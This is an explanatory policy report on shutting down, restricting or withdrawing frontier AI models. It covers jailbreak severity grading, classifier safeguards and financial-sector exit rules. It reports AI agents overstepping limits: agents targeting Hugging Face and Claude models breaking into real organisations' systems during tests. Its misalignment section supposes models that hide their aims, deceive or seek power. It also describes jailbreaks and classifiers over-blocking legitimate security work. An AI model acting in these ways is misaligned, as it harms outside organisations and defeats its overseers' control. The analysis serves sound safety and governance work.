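A mistaken shutdown can be reversed, but its effects can be only partly undone. If an order takes effect before a court has considered it, the developer may win its case and get its model back only after its customers have missed deadlines, paid for a hurried move to another model or lost customers of their own. Those customers might not have a part in the case, since the order is addressed to the developer.

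California's answer is to have orders take effect immediately only in emergencies, when the danger can't wait for a court hearing. A company could contest any other corrective order in court before it had to comply. If the state wanted a stronger filter or a better monitoring system, for instance, the model could stay available during the dispute.

This is a good reply on behalf of developers, and it protects people who depend on a model from losing it over a dispute that could have waited. It doesn't help those who lose a model in a supposed emergency that turns out to have been a mistake. A time limit would help them. If an order lapsed after a few days unless a judge renewed it, officials could still stop a model within the hour, but they would soon have to show their evidence. The June order against Fable 5 had no such limit.

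## The case for restricting only the dangerous use

Withdrawing a model takes it away from everyone, although usually only a few people misuse it, and only for a few kinds of task. Supporters of restriction therefore want the developer to block those people or tasks first, and to withdraw the model only if that fails.

One argument for staged shutdown is that nobody can build a model that resists every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article for security professionals, describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new ones. Officials who learn of a jailbreak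 therefore need to know how much harm it makes possible and whether a measure short of withdrawal would contain it.

### A toolbox from 2023

O'Brien and colleagues gave an early and detailed account of the smaller measures. They sort what a developer can do into five kinds:

| Kind of measure | Examples | What customers keep |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Block certain users, or admit only those on an approved list | The whole model, for anyone still admitted |
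| By frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications | The whole model, but less of it |
| By ability | Filter dangerous answers, or limit how far the model can act on its own | Most tasks |
| By use | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing | Uses outside the ban |
| Full shutdown | Remove the model from the market, or bar its return until an independent review | Only their fallbacks |

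A developer can combine these measures. In one hypothetical example, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, which makes agents built on its model much more useful. Some people then use these agents to destabilise a small country's government, and others use them to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved, such as emergency services and energy firms. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the attackers.

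The approved list in that example has to exist before the incident. O'Brien and colleagues divide the developer's work into four phases, borrowed from cybersecurity. In the first, preparation, the developer decides what would trigger each measure and who may order it. It also agrees on fallbacks with customers whose services could hurt people if they failed, and writes contracts that let it restrict the model. In the second phase, it monitors the model in use and sorts real incidents from false alarms. In the third, it responds to a real incident by carrying out the chosen measure, alerting governments and other developers, and moving customers to their fallbacks. In the fourth, it repairs the model, restores service and looks for the cause.

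The paper accepts that developers sometimes need an emergency shutdown, as nuclear plants do, but warns that it could break customers' software and, in some industries, lead to deaths. It also expects developers to hesitate because customers may leave for a less careful competitor, and they will probably hesitate more as more people depend on a model. If developers have a milder measure available, they can act sooner and on weaker evidence.

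By the same arithmetic as for an immediate shutdown, weaker evidence of danger can justify a filter. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and withdrawing the model $1 billion, withdrawal is worthwhile when the chance of catastrophe is above one in 1,000. An equally effective filter that costs $10 million is worthwhile above one in 100,000. If the filter would prevent the catastrophe only half the time, it is still worth using above one in 50,000, but withdrawal becomes the better choice above about one in 500. A developer should therefore start with the filter and withdraw the model if the evidence of danger becomes much stronger.

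O'Brien and colleagues also describe a case where a company is right to go straight to full withdrawal. Someone leaks another firm's powerful model, and people use it to write prompts that defeat the company's filters faster than its staff can repair them. The company's model starts giving out dangerous information, including a process for making airborne rabies. The company decides against keeping trusted customers connected because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A staged shutdown that spares trusted customers would have the same weakness.

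### What developers have adopted

Most large developers now have some version of the preparation phase in writing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft formed in 2023, counts more than a dozen firms that have published frameworks for managing severe risks, including all of its members. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls that members use or are researching against weapons development, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, along with the known limits of those controls.

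Developers seem to have made less progress on deciding when to use these controls. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. O'Brien and colleagues asked for thresholds and named decision-makers in 2023.

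Monitoring has improved, though it conflicts with privacy. Some business customers have arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data, which makes it hard to spot misuse spread over many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company began a public test of a system that flags such misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

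### The filter that brought Fable 5 back

Fable 5 returned with one more restriction than it had at launch. It already had classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers gets answers from within this margin, which are unlikely to help an attacker. Fable 5 launched with a wider margin than any earlier Claude model.

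The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop this. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well Fable 5 resists new ones. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a hundred blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Anthropic also says that the rare answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need.

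The drawback is that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish a figure for the increase when it announced the change. The Resilient Cyber article describes an example, in which the system switched to Opus 4.8 while the writer was using Fable 5 to find recent research on jailbreaks. Many of the people affected probably work to protect computer systems. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a Scale AI guide by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and it counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure of the model.

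A classifier has trouble telling defenders from attackers because they often ask for the same thing. In a later post, Anthropic explained that it blocks requests for ransomware and sabotage outright, but also blocks penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems. A penetration test is legitimate if the owner has given permission, but a classifier can't confirm that from the request. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. Approving users in advance would therefore reduce the amount of legitimate work that the restriction blocks.

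The security benefit of the new classifier is less clear. Anthropic's own tests found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had, so the system may pass a blocked request to a model that can answer it. If those tests were sound, the classifier did little to limit what an attacker could learn from the reported technique. It may still stop people from extending that technique to flaws that only Fable 5 could find, and it helped persuade the government to lift its order. Customers were clearly better off having some requests sent to a weaker model than losing Fable 5 entirely for 19 days.

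Outside testing suggests that Fable 5's restrictions are fairly strong. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published four weeks after the model's return, the research group FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. A government could therefore reasonably accept one developer's promise to restrict dangerous uses while doubting the same promise from another.

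### Grading a jailbreak

To choose a rung of the ladder, a developer needs a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed a measure that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A fuller draft, which followed within days, rates Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

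The rating depends on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Two hypothetical cases illustrate the scale. In the mild one, a user wraps a request in a long story and gets the model to point out a flaw in an old version of a blogging program, which free scanning tools also find. In the severe one, someone publishes a paragraph that anyone can paste before a request to make the model find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, faster than experts could.

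| Criterion | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: free tools find the same flaw | Highest: speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Zero: works on a single flaw | Highest: works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: needs many careful attempts | Highest: works the first time |
| Discoverability | Highest: the story is on a public forum | Highest: the paragraph is on a public forum |
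| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores, so the story in the mild case is CJS-0 even though anyone can find it. For other jailbreaks, the developer adds up the four scores, and the highest totals fall in CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The developer may then raise the level but not lower it. For example, if only a trusted researcher knew the paragraph in the severe case, it would score zero for discoverability and its total would fall, but the developer could still raise the level if it saw no way to fix the problem soon.

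By Anthropic's account, the technique that led to the June order would probably have rated CJS-0. Several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. But Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, and the company's tests covered what the technique had produced so far, while officials may have worried about what it could produce next.

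Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find it before then would have been serious, but today any scanner can detect it. Capability gain is a sensible way to judge a withdrawal, because removing one model does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. They often can. When Oathout and colleagues tried 1,849 prompts for cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of them, while every leading closed model did so for less than 16%. But if all models improve together, each new jailbreak may score low even as attackers become far more capable.

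The scale also leaves out what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber's article points out that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's critical systems than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS has a similar gap, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using it as the main basis for federal repair deadlines. A developer could restrict agents first and leave chatbots alone.

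Other companies have since taken up the idea of a common scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It seems to be a successor to Anthropic's draft, since it also grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use.

A severity rating still doesn't determine the response. For the most severe cases, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately. It didn't say in either of its two posts at what level it would withdraw the model.

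### When there is no time to grade

Grading may take too long in an emergency. Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent about two weeks reviewing the June jailbreak, and a serious attack could be over in that time.

A developer can restrict a model broadly at first, then make the restrictions more selective. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone using a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting and limits the model to safety-critical customers on an approved list. Everyone else gets the previous model until the developer has fixed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest automatic triggers for cases where people would respond too slowly. Anthropic can change the size of its safety margin, so it might block nearly all security work for a day while its staff investigate, provided it can make the change quickly.

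Widening the classifier's margin seems a good response to most jailbreaks, since a day of excessive blocking does limited damage. However, Anthropic promises to act "upon confirmation of severity", which means grading the jailbreak first. If a jailbreak is suspected to be critical, it would be safer to widen the margin before grading it. A wider margin would also be useless against a jailbreak that disables the classifier, in which case the developer may have to withdraw the model.

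### When the developer grades itself

A developer loses money when it withdraws a model, so it has a reason to rate jailbreaks as mild. Resilient Cyber's article compares this to software vendors scoring their own flaws, and warns that others may not trust the results. The rule against lowering a score helps only a little, because the developer still chooses the four scores that go into it. A developer that finds no capability gain can end the assessment at that point.

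Outsiders can check some of this work. Anthropic says that researchers at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, although the center had rejected a first set of changes as inadequate. Anthropic has also opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* explains that anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it once the timing is agreed, and report it to other developers. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, which leaves out jailbreaks that help with biological weapons.

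Someone other than the developers could also own the scale. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* already rates jailbreak tactics from 0 to 10 for a programme that pays researchers to find them. Resilient Cyber's article favours OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks and is developing a scoring system for AI. The article's author helped found the scoring project and so has a stake in it, but the project's members include government agencies as well as AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum would be less independent, because its members make the models that the scale would grade.

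### When the fault is in the model's aims

Restricting misuse makes sense if the danger comes from certain customers or requests. It may fail if the model itself pursues aims its developer didn't intend, a problem known as misalignment. Such a model could do harm during an ordinary task for an honest customer, when a filter for suspicious requests would have nothing to block.

Models have already caused harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed its agents to target Hugging Face, though it had reduced their safeguards for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that got into the systems of three real organisations during tests. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports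 that Anthropic cited such incidents in August when it raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". The rating covers lesser harms from misalignment, such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions.

A developer can still restrict what a misaligned model is able to do. Two of the measures O'Brien and colleagues list, limits on autonomous action and on tools, would work whatever the customer asked for. If the model misbehaves only in certain settings, such as long cybersecurity tasks, the developer could block its use in them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment of this kind is less likely to come from customers' use than from the company's own use of its models. If so, withdrawing a model from customers would leave most of the danger.

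These replies work only if the developer knows roughly how far the misbehaviour extends. If a model hides its aims, the developer may not know which abilities to limit, and even a chatbot without tools can mislead the people who rely on it. O'Brien and colleagues themselves list deception and power-seeking among the reasons for a full shutdown. Moving customers back to an older model might not help either, because it could have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing earlier versions too.

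## The case for staged exit, and the financial rules behind it

When restricting a model can't contain a danger and the developer has to withdraw it, its users still have payments to process and patients to treat. The case for a staged exit starts from their needs. On this view, a service should be able to keep running if it loses any one supplier, so its operator should plan for losing each supplier while that supplier is still working normally. The developer can then withdraw the model in steps, keeping it available longest for the users who need the most time to move.

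Preparation also helps those who want to stop a dangerous model early, because it lowers the extra cost of an immediate shutdown. If tested fallbacks reduced that cost from $1 billion to $100 million, a one in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe would be enough to justify the shutdown, instead of one in 1,000, so officials could act on a much weaker suspicion.

Withdrawing a model in steps also spreads out the rush to replace it. If every customer of a popular model switched to competing models in the same hour, their providers might not have enough computing power, and a hospital's requests would queue with everyone else's. The order in which users lose access matters, because those who leave early may take up the spare capacity before the hospital switches.

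The developer would have to limit the delay to known organisations that run important services, so that attackers don't get more time too. It would therefore need to know which organisations those are and what they would lose, and in most industries nobody has collected that information.

Financial regulators have begun to collect this information. Banks faced this problem before they used much AI, when they moved their systems onto computers rented from a few cloud companies. An outage in October 2025 hit many financial firms at once, according to *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

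### What a European bank must prepare

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in 2022, has applied since January 2025. It covers banks, insurers, exchanges and most other financial firms, along with the technology services they buy. A model that a bank rents over the internet would almost certainly be one of these services.

Under Article 28, a bank remains fully responsible for its legal duties even when it buys technology from others. It must keep a register of its technology contracts and mark those that support a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. It needs an exit strategy for each marked contract.

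The strategy has to allow for the supplier failing, the service getting worse or the bank ending the contract. In each case the bank must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving customers a worse service. It must write down, test and periodically review its exit plan. It must also find an alternative, either another supplier or its own staff and systems, and plan how to move its data there. Contingency measures must keep the business going in the meantime.

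Article 28 also lists circumstances in which the bank must be free to end the contract, including evidence of weakness in how the supplier manages technology risk. A bank might argue that an AI developer had shown such weakness if the developer's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company.

Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a software vendor's guide, explains that banks write a separate exit plan for each contract. Separate plans could hide a shared weakness. Suppose a bank buys fraud screening, customer service and programming tools from three vendors that all use the same model. Each plan could look sound and name another of the three vendors as the fallback, but the bank could still lose all three services when the developer withdraws the model. Article 29 partly addresses this by requiring the bank to consider, before signing a contract, whether it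 already relies on the same supplier or a closely connected one, and whether a long chain of subcontractors would stop it from monitoring the service properly.

### What the supplier has to promise

Article 30 requires contracts for critical or important functions to include a "mandatory adequate transition period", during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves elsewhere. The regulation sets no fixed length, but the period has to suit the complexity of the service, so the two companies must negotiate it. Anthropic's promise of at least 60 days' notice before an ordinary retirement might be enough for a simple use of a model and too short for a complicated one.

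National regulators supervise the bank, not the developer, so the bank is mainly responsible for making sure the contract includes the clause. If a developer refuses to promise a transition period, the bank should in principle not use its model for a critical function.

Another clause in Article 30 could be more useful in an emergency, because it requires the supplier to notify the bank of any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to provide the service as agreed. In June, Anthropic reportedly knew nine hours before users lost Fable 5 that the government wanted it offline. Few banks would have used such a new model for a critical function, but one that had could have argued that its contract entitled it to a warning during those hours. Article 30 leaves the timing to the parties, so the bank would have had a stronger case if its contract had set a deadline in hours.

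### Suppliers that many banks share

A bank can plan its own exit but can't easily see how many other banks would leave at the same time. Article 31 therefore requires the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets to identify critical technology providers for the whole sector.

The authorities must consider how badly a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that use it are, how far those firms rely on it for critical functions, and how hard the provider would be to replace. Indirect reliance counts, so an AI developer could qualify because of banks that use its model only through another company's software. The last criterion covers the number of alternatives and the cost and time of switching to one. Several companies sell capable models, but a developer might still qualify if its customers would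 need months to switch.

The authorities drew up the first list by starting with the registers that firms keep under Article 28, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The combined registers show who depends on whom across an industry, and an AI developer would need that information to plan a staged withdrawal.

The list, published on November 18, 2025, names 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) says they include large cloud providers, data-centre operators, network companies and makers of financial technology. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft are on the list, but Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are not.

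At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials indicated that dedicated AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight work under DORA, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but Business Quarter found no timetable for this. A provider can also apply for designation itself under Article 31, and the authorities must decide within six months.

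Once a provider from outside the EU is on the list, it has 12 months to set up a subsidiary in the EU. If it doesn't, financial firms in the EU may no longer use it. The subsidiary gives European officials someone to question and an office to inspect. A subsidiary wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the American order covered transfers to foreigners anywhere.

One of the three authorities becomes the provider's lead overseer. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, such as new contract terms that make the provider less of a single point of failure. A provider that withholds documents or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months, or at most about half a percent of a year's turnover in total. The provider can reject a recommendation without penalty, but it must explain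 why, and the overseer will normally name it publicly if the explanation is inadequate.

### The power to make banks stop using a supplier

The overseer cannot shut a provider down, but under Article 42 the regulators who supervise financial firms can order those firms to suspend their use of a provider's service, in part or completely, if the provider leaves a risk unaddressed. The suspension lasts until the provider deals with the risk. If necessary, the regulators can also make the firms end their contracts. The provider's other customers keep the service, so the order restricts one group of users rather than withdrawing the service.

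Under the regulation, the power is a last resort. Before using it, regulators must consider how serious the problem is, how long it has lasted, whether the provider acted deliberately and whether the failure helped someone commit a financial crime. They must also consider whether suspension would endanger the continuity of a firm's business, even after the firm has done what it can to avoid disruption. Because this is only one of several considerations, regulators can still order a suspension that they know will hurt some banks. They must then give the banks enough time to adjust their contracts and carry out their exit plans, and the provider must cooperate with the banks.

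The European Union's rules also require the lead overseer to try to minimise disruption to customers that aren't financial firms. Before making a recommendation, the overseer gives the provider 30 days to show how the change would affect these customers and to suggest ways of reducing the harm. An AI developer could use that time to explain, for example, that a change meant for banks would break a tool used in hospitals.

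This process takes months, whereas Anthropic carried out the June order in less than five hours. After the first 30 days, the provider has 60 days to accept or reject the recommendation. If a bank then fails to deal with the risk, its regulator warns it that a decision may follow within another 60 days. If everyone takes the full time, these steps take about five months, not counting the original inspection and the time the bank needs to leave.

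### How much disruption Britain allows

Article 28 requires an exit without disruption, which no bank could honestly promise if a supplier disappeared overnight. British rules that came into force in March 2022 instead require each firm to decide how much disruption it could allow. The rules come from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers.

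A firm first identifies its important business services, meaning services to outside customers whose disruption could cause those customers intolerable harm or threaten the firm or the financial system. Letting customers make payments would normally count, but running the staff payroll would not. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the longest disruption it can allow, and it can add other limits where time alone is a poor measure. It then maps the people, systems and suppliers behind the service and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. Firms had until March 2025 to be able to stay within their tolerances.

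Under the rules, firms assume that a disruption has happened, whatever its cause. This approach suits the withdrawal of an AI model, because a bank has little basis for estimating how likely a withdrawal is but can still find out how it would respond to one.

The PRA also expects firms that outsource to have a plan for leaving each important supplier. The plan has to cover an orderly exit, which the firm chooses for commercial reasons, and a stressed exit, in which the supplier fails or has to stop suddenly. The PRA doesn't prescribe a method. A firm can move to another supplier, take the work in-house or use a temporary arrangement that it wouldn't want to keep, provided its important services continue within their tolerances. A bank that loses a model could therefore use a slow manual process for a few days, if it had checked that the process was fast enough.

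Britain's critical third parties regime also regulates the suppliers themselves. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists some of their duties, including managing the risks to their critical services and communicating promptly with regulators and client firms, particularly during major incidents. As in the EU, client firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

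Under the regime, a designated provider must be ready for any of its systemic services to end for any reason, presumably including a government order. It needs arrangements to end the service in an orderly and timely way, transfer it to another supplier where applicable, and return its clients' data and other assets. If Anthropic were under this regime, it would have to plan for an event like that of June 12 before the letter arrived, and regulators could ask to see the plan.

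The British regulators have somewhat stronger powers over providers than the European overseer has. They can make binding rules for providers and give them directions. As a last resort, they can stop a provider that breaks the rules from serving financial firms.

### Who is on the British list

The Treasury decides which companies come under the regime. The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK (*UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, 2026). On November 17 the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). None of the nine is a dedicated AI developer.

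In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that an AI provider could come under the regime if a failure of its services would threaten financial stability. But the evidence in April suggested that financial firms weren't yet using generative AI or agents in a way that created such a threat. The Bank expected the risk to grow, "potentially rapidly".

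The committee welcomed the July designations and said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as their use in finance expands, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026). The minister responsible, Rachel Blake, has told the committee in a letter that she expects further designations but intends to keep the number small (quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime*, 2026).

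Supervising the cloud companies doesn't fully protect banks from losing an AI model. The government could argue that it covers much of the risk, since many banks presumably reach models through these companies, and Google Cloud also sells Google's own models. But oversight extends only to the services that regulators consider systemic, which may not include AI models. More importantly, a cloud company can't guarantee access to another developer's model. In June, Amazon removed Fable 5 from its platform because Anthropic asked it to, and this would have happened even if a regulator had found no fault with Amazon's own systems.

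American rules are looser. Guidance from 2023 advises banks to plan for ending a supplier relationship and possibly moving to another supplier, but unlike DORA in Europe, it isn't binding. Federal regulators can examine some companies that serve banks, but they have no public list of critical technology providers like Europe's. The agencies have proposed new guidance, and banks and credit unions have until December 16 to comment on it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Regulators Extend Third-Party Risk Comment Deadline to Dec. 16* (2026). For now, the US government seems to require less of its banks than the EU or Britain does, even though it is the government best placed to cut off the leading American models.

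### How a bank might lose its fraud-screening model

As an example, a fictional British bank treats customer payments as its important business service and has set an impact tolerance of four hours, so no genuine payment should wait longer than that. The service includes fraud screening, in which fixed rules clear or block most payments in under a second. An AI model examines the doubtful ones, about 1,000 an hour at busy times, and recommends whether to release them.

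The bank has a contract only with the vendor of its screening software, and its first dependency map stops there. When it asks the vendor which companies the software relies on, it learns of two more that could stop the screening. The full map has four parts:

| Part of the screening | Who provides it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The bank | A second copy in another data centre |
| Screening software | The vendor | Staff working from the bank's own records |
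| Hosting for the model | A cloud company | A backup model on a different cloud |
| The model | An AI developer | The same backup model, from a different developer |

If the developer withdraws the model, requests start to fail and doubtful payments pile up, with 1,000 new ones arriving each hour. The bank has 40 trained staff who can each check ten payments an hour, or 400 in total, but it needs an hour to call them in. Six hours after the withdrawal, they have worked for five hours and checked 2,000 payments, which are the ones that arrived in the first two hours. The next payment in the queue has now waited four hours. The bank must therefore have its backup model running within six hours, compared with four if it had no staff to check payments, and the backup must handle new payments as fast as they arrive.

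The bank also sets a second limit, on the value of payments it may release without a check. Otherwise, it could meet the four-hour limit by releasing every doubtful payment unchecked, including fraudulent ones.

To test the plan, the bank replays a busy Friday's payments on a copy of its system and makes every request to the model fail. The first test takes eight hours because the only vendor engineer with permission to change the model setting is on a flight. The longest wait is five hours and 12 minutes, which exceeds the bank's tolerance. The bank has the vendor give two more people permission and tests again. This time the switch takes three hours, and the longest wait is two hours and 12 minutes.

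The backup only has to last until the bank has chosen a permanent replacement, which could be a new supplier or the backup itself. The rest of the exit plan covers making that choice, recovering the bank's data and negotiating a contract, work that may take months. If the old vendor can run its software on another model, it can keep providing the screening during the contract's transition period while the bank does this work.

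The tests also show how much notice the bank needs. Before the fix, switching took eight hours, so the bank would have needed an hour and 20 minutes' warning to stay within its tolerance. It could have used that time to call in the staff and begin the switch. After the fix, it needs no warning. A developer with such figures from its most important customers could give notice to those that needed it, and would have no reason to delay a withdrawal for the rest.

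Some companies go further and keep the alternative running all the time. Form3, one of the nine designated firms in Britain, runs its payment services on several clouds at once, according to Wraight. A bank could similarly send a tenth of its doubtful payments to the backup model every day. It would pay for two models but would notice at once if the backup stopped working.

### When the product is the hazard

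Regulators wrote these rules for suppliers that might fail, such as a cloud company whose data centre floods. Keeping a failing supplier going for another month may be expensive, but it seldom endangers anyone else, whereas a dangerous model can harm people who don't use it for as long as it stays on. If each extra hour carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, the expected cost is $1 million an hour. Giving a bank three more hours to switch would then cost $3 million, which might well be worth it, but a 60-day transition period would cost about $1.4 billion.

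The criteria in Article 42 reflect this background. They include the danger to a bank's business if it has to stop using a service, and the possibility that the provider's failings have helped someone commit a financial crime, but not the danger to people outside finance if the bank keeps using the service. A regulator that followed these criteria could therefore give a bank months to stop using a model, even if someone else was using the same model to help build a weapon.

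The transition period in Article 30 creates a more direct conflict. If a government orders a withdrawal, the developer can presumably say that the law prevents it from keeping its promise to the bank. A developer that decides on its own that its model is too dangerous can't say this. Unless the contract makes an exception for safety, the developer must either break the contract or keep the model running when it should be free to act quickly.

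Giving extra time only to banks and other vetted customers could even make things worse if the fault is in the model's own aims. The customers with the best claim to extra time use the model for payments, medical care and other essential work, where a model pursuing its own aims could do the most damage.

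## How much harm a fast withdrawal prevents

Every hour of notice gives customers more time to prepare but also leaves a possibly dangerous model running. A simple calculation with invented amounts illustrates how to balance the two. Nobody has measured most of these amounts for a real model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Hours of notice | To be chosen |
| h | Expected harm per hour if the alarm is true | $10 million |
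| p | Chance that the alarm is true | 20% |
| s | Share of the harm that withdrawal would remove | 50% |
| D | Cost of the disruption if customers get no notice | $100 million |
| τ | Time over which notice reduces that cost | 24 hours |

The developer wants to choose n so as to make this total as small as possible:

p·s·h·n + D·e^(−n/τ)

The term p·s·h·n is the expected harm during the notice period that an immediate withdrawal would have prevented. The term D·e^(−n/τ) is the disruption that remains despite the notice. In the example, this disruption falls from $100 million with no notice to about $37 million with 24 hours' notice and $14 million with 48.

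Each hour of notice adds p·s·h = $1 million in expected harm. The first hour saves about $4 million in disruption, so it is well worth giving. Each later hour saves less, and the developer should stop when one more hour would save only as much as the harm it adds. That happens at n = τ·ln(D/(p·s·h·τ)), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, this is about 34 hours, for a total cost of $58 million. Giving one or two days' notice instead would cost only about $3 million more, so the developer need not be exact.

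If p·s·h·τ is at least as large as D, even the first hour of notice costs more than it saves, and the best notice is zero. For example, if investigators become certain that the alarm is true, p rises from 20% to 100%, the expected harm rises to $5 million an hour, and the developer should cut everyone off at once. The best notice reaches zero when p is about 83%.

### Two deadlines instead of one

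Now suppose the total danger and disruption are the same as before, but the developer can divide its customers into anonymous accounts and vetted organisations. The anonymous accounts create most of the danger, while the vetted organisations would suffer most of the disruption.

| | Everyone together | Anonymous accounts | Vetted organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption with no notice | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
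| Expected harm per hour (p·s·h) | $1 million | $0.9 million | $0.1 million |
| Best notice | 34 hours | None | 84 hours |
| Total cost at that notice | $58 million | $20 million | $11 million |

With two deadlines instead of one, the total cost falls from $58 million to $31 million. The anonymous accounts lose the model sooner, and the vetted organisations keep it two days longer.

Staging is still better when the danger is greater. If the expected harm is $5 million an hour, split between the groups in the same proportions, the best choice with a single deadline is to give no notice, at a total cost of $100 million. With separate deadlines, the best choice is still to give the vetted organisations about 45 hours' notice, and the total cost is $55 million.

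Staging helps only if the groups differ in how much danger they pose relative to the disruption they would suffer. If the vetted organisations accounted for 80% of the danger as well as 80% of the disruption, the formula would give both groups the same 34 hours, and staging would have no benefit. This could easily happen if the fault were in the model's own aims, because the harm from each group would then depend on how much it used the model, or if attackers broke into vetted customers' accounts.

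### Where the calculation breaks down

The biggest problem is that nobody knows h. Each tenfold increase in it shortens the best notice period by 55 hours. If the harm in the example were $1 million an hour instead of $10 million, customers should get almost 90 hours, and at $100 million they should get none. An official who can't tell which figure is closer to the truth will learn little from the formula.

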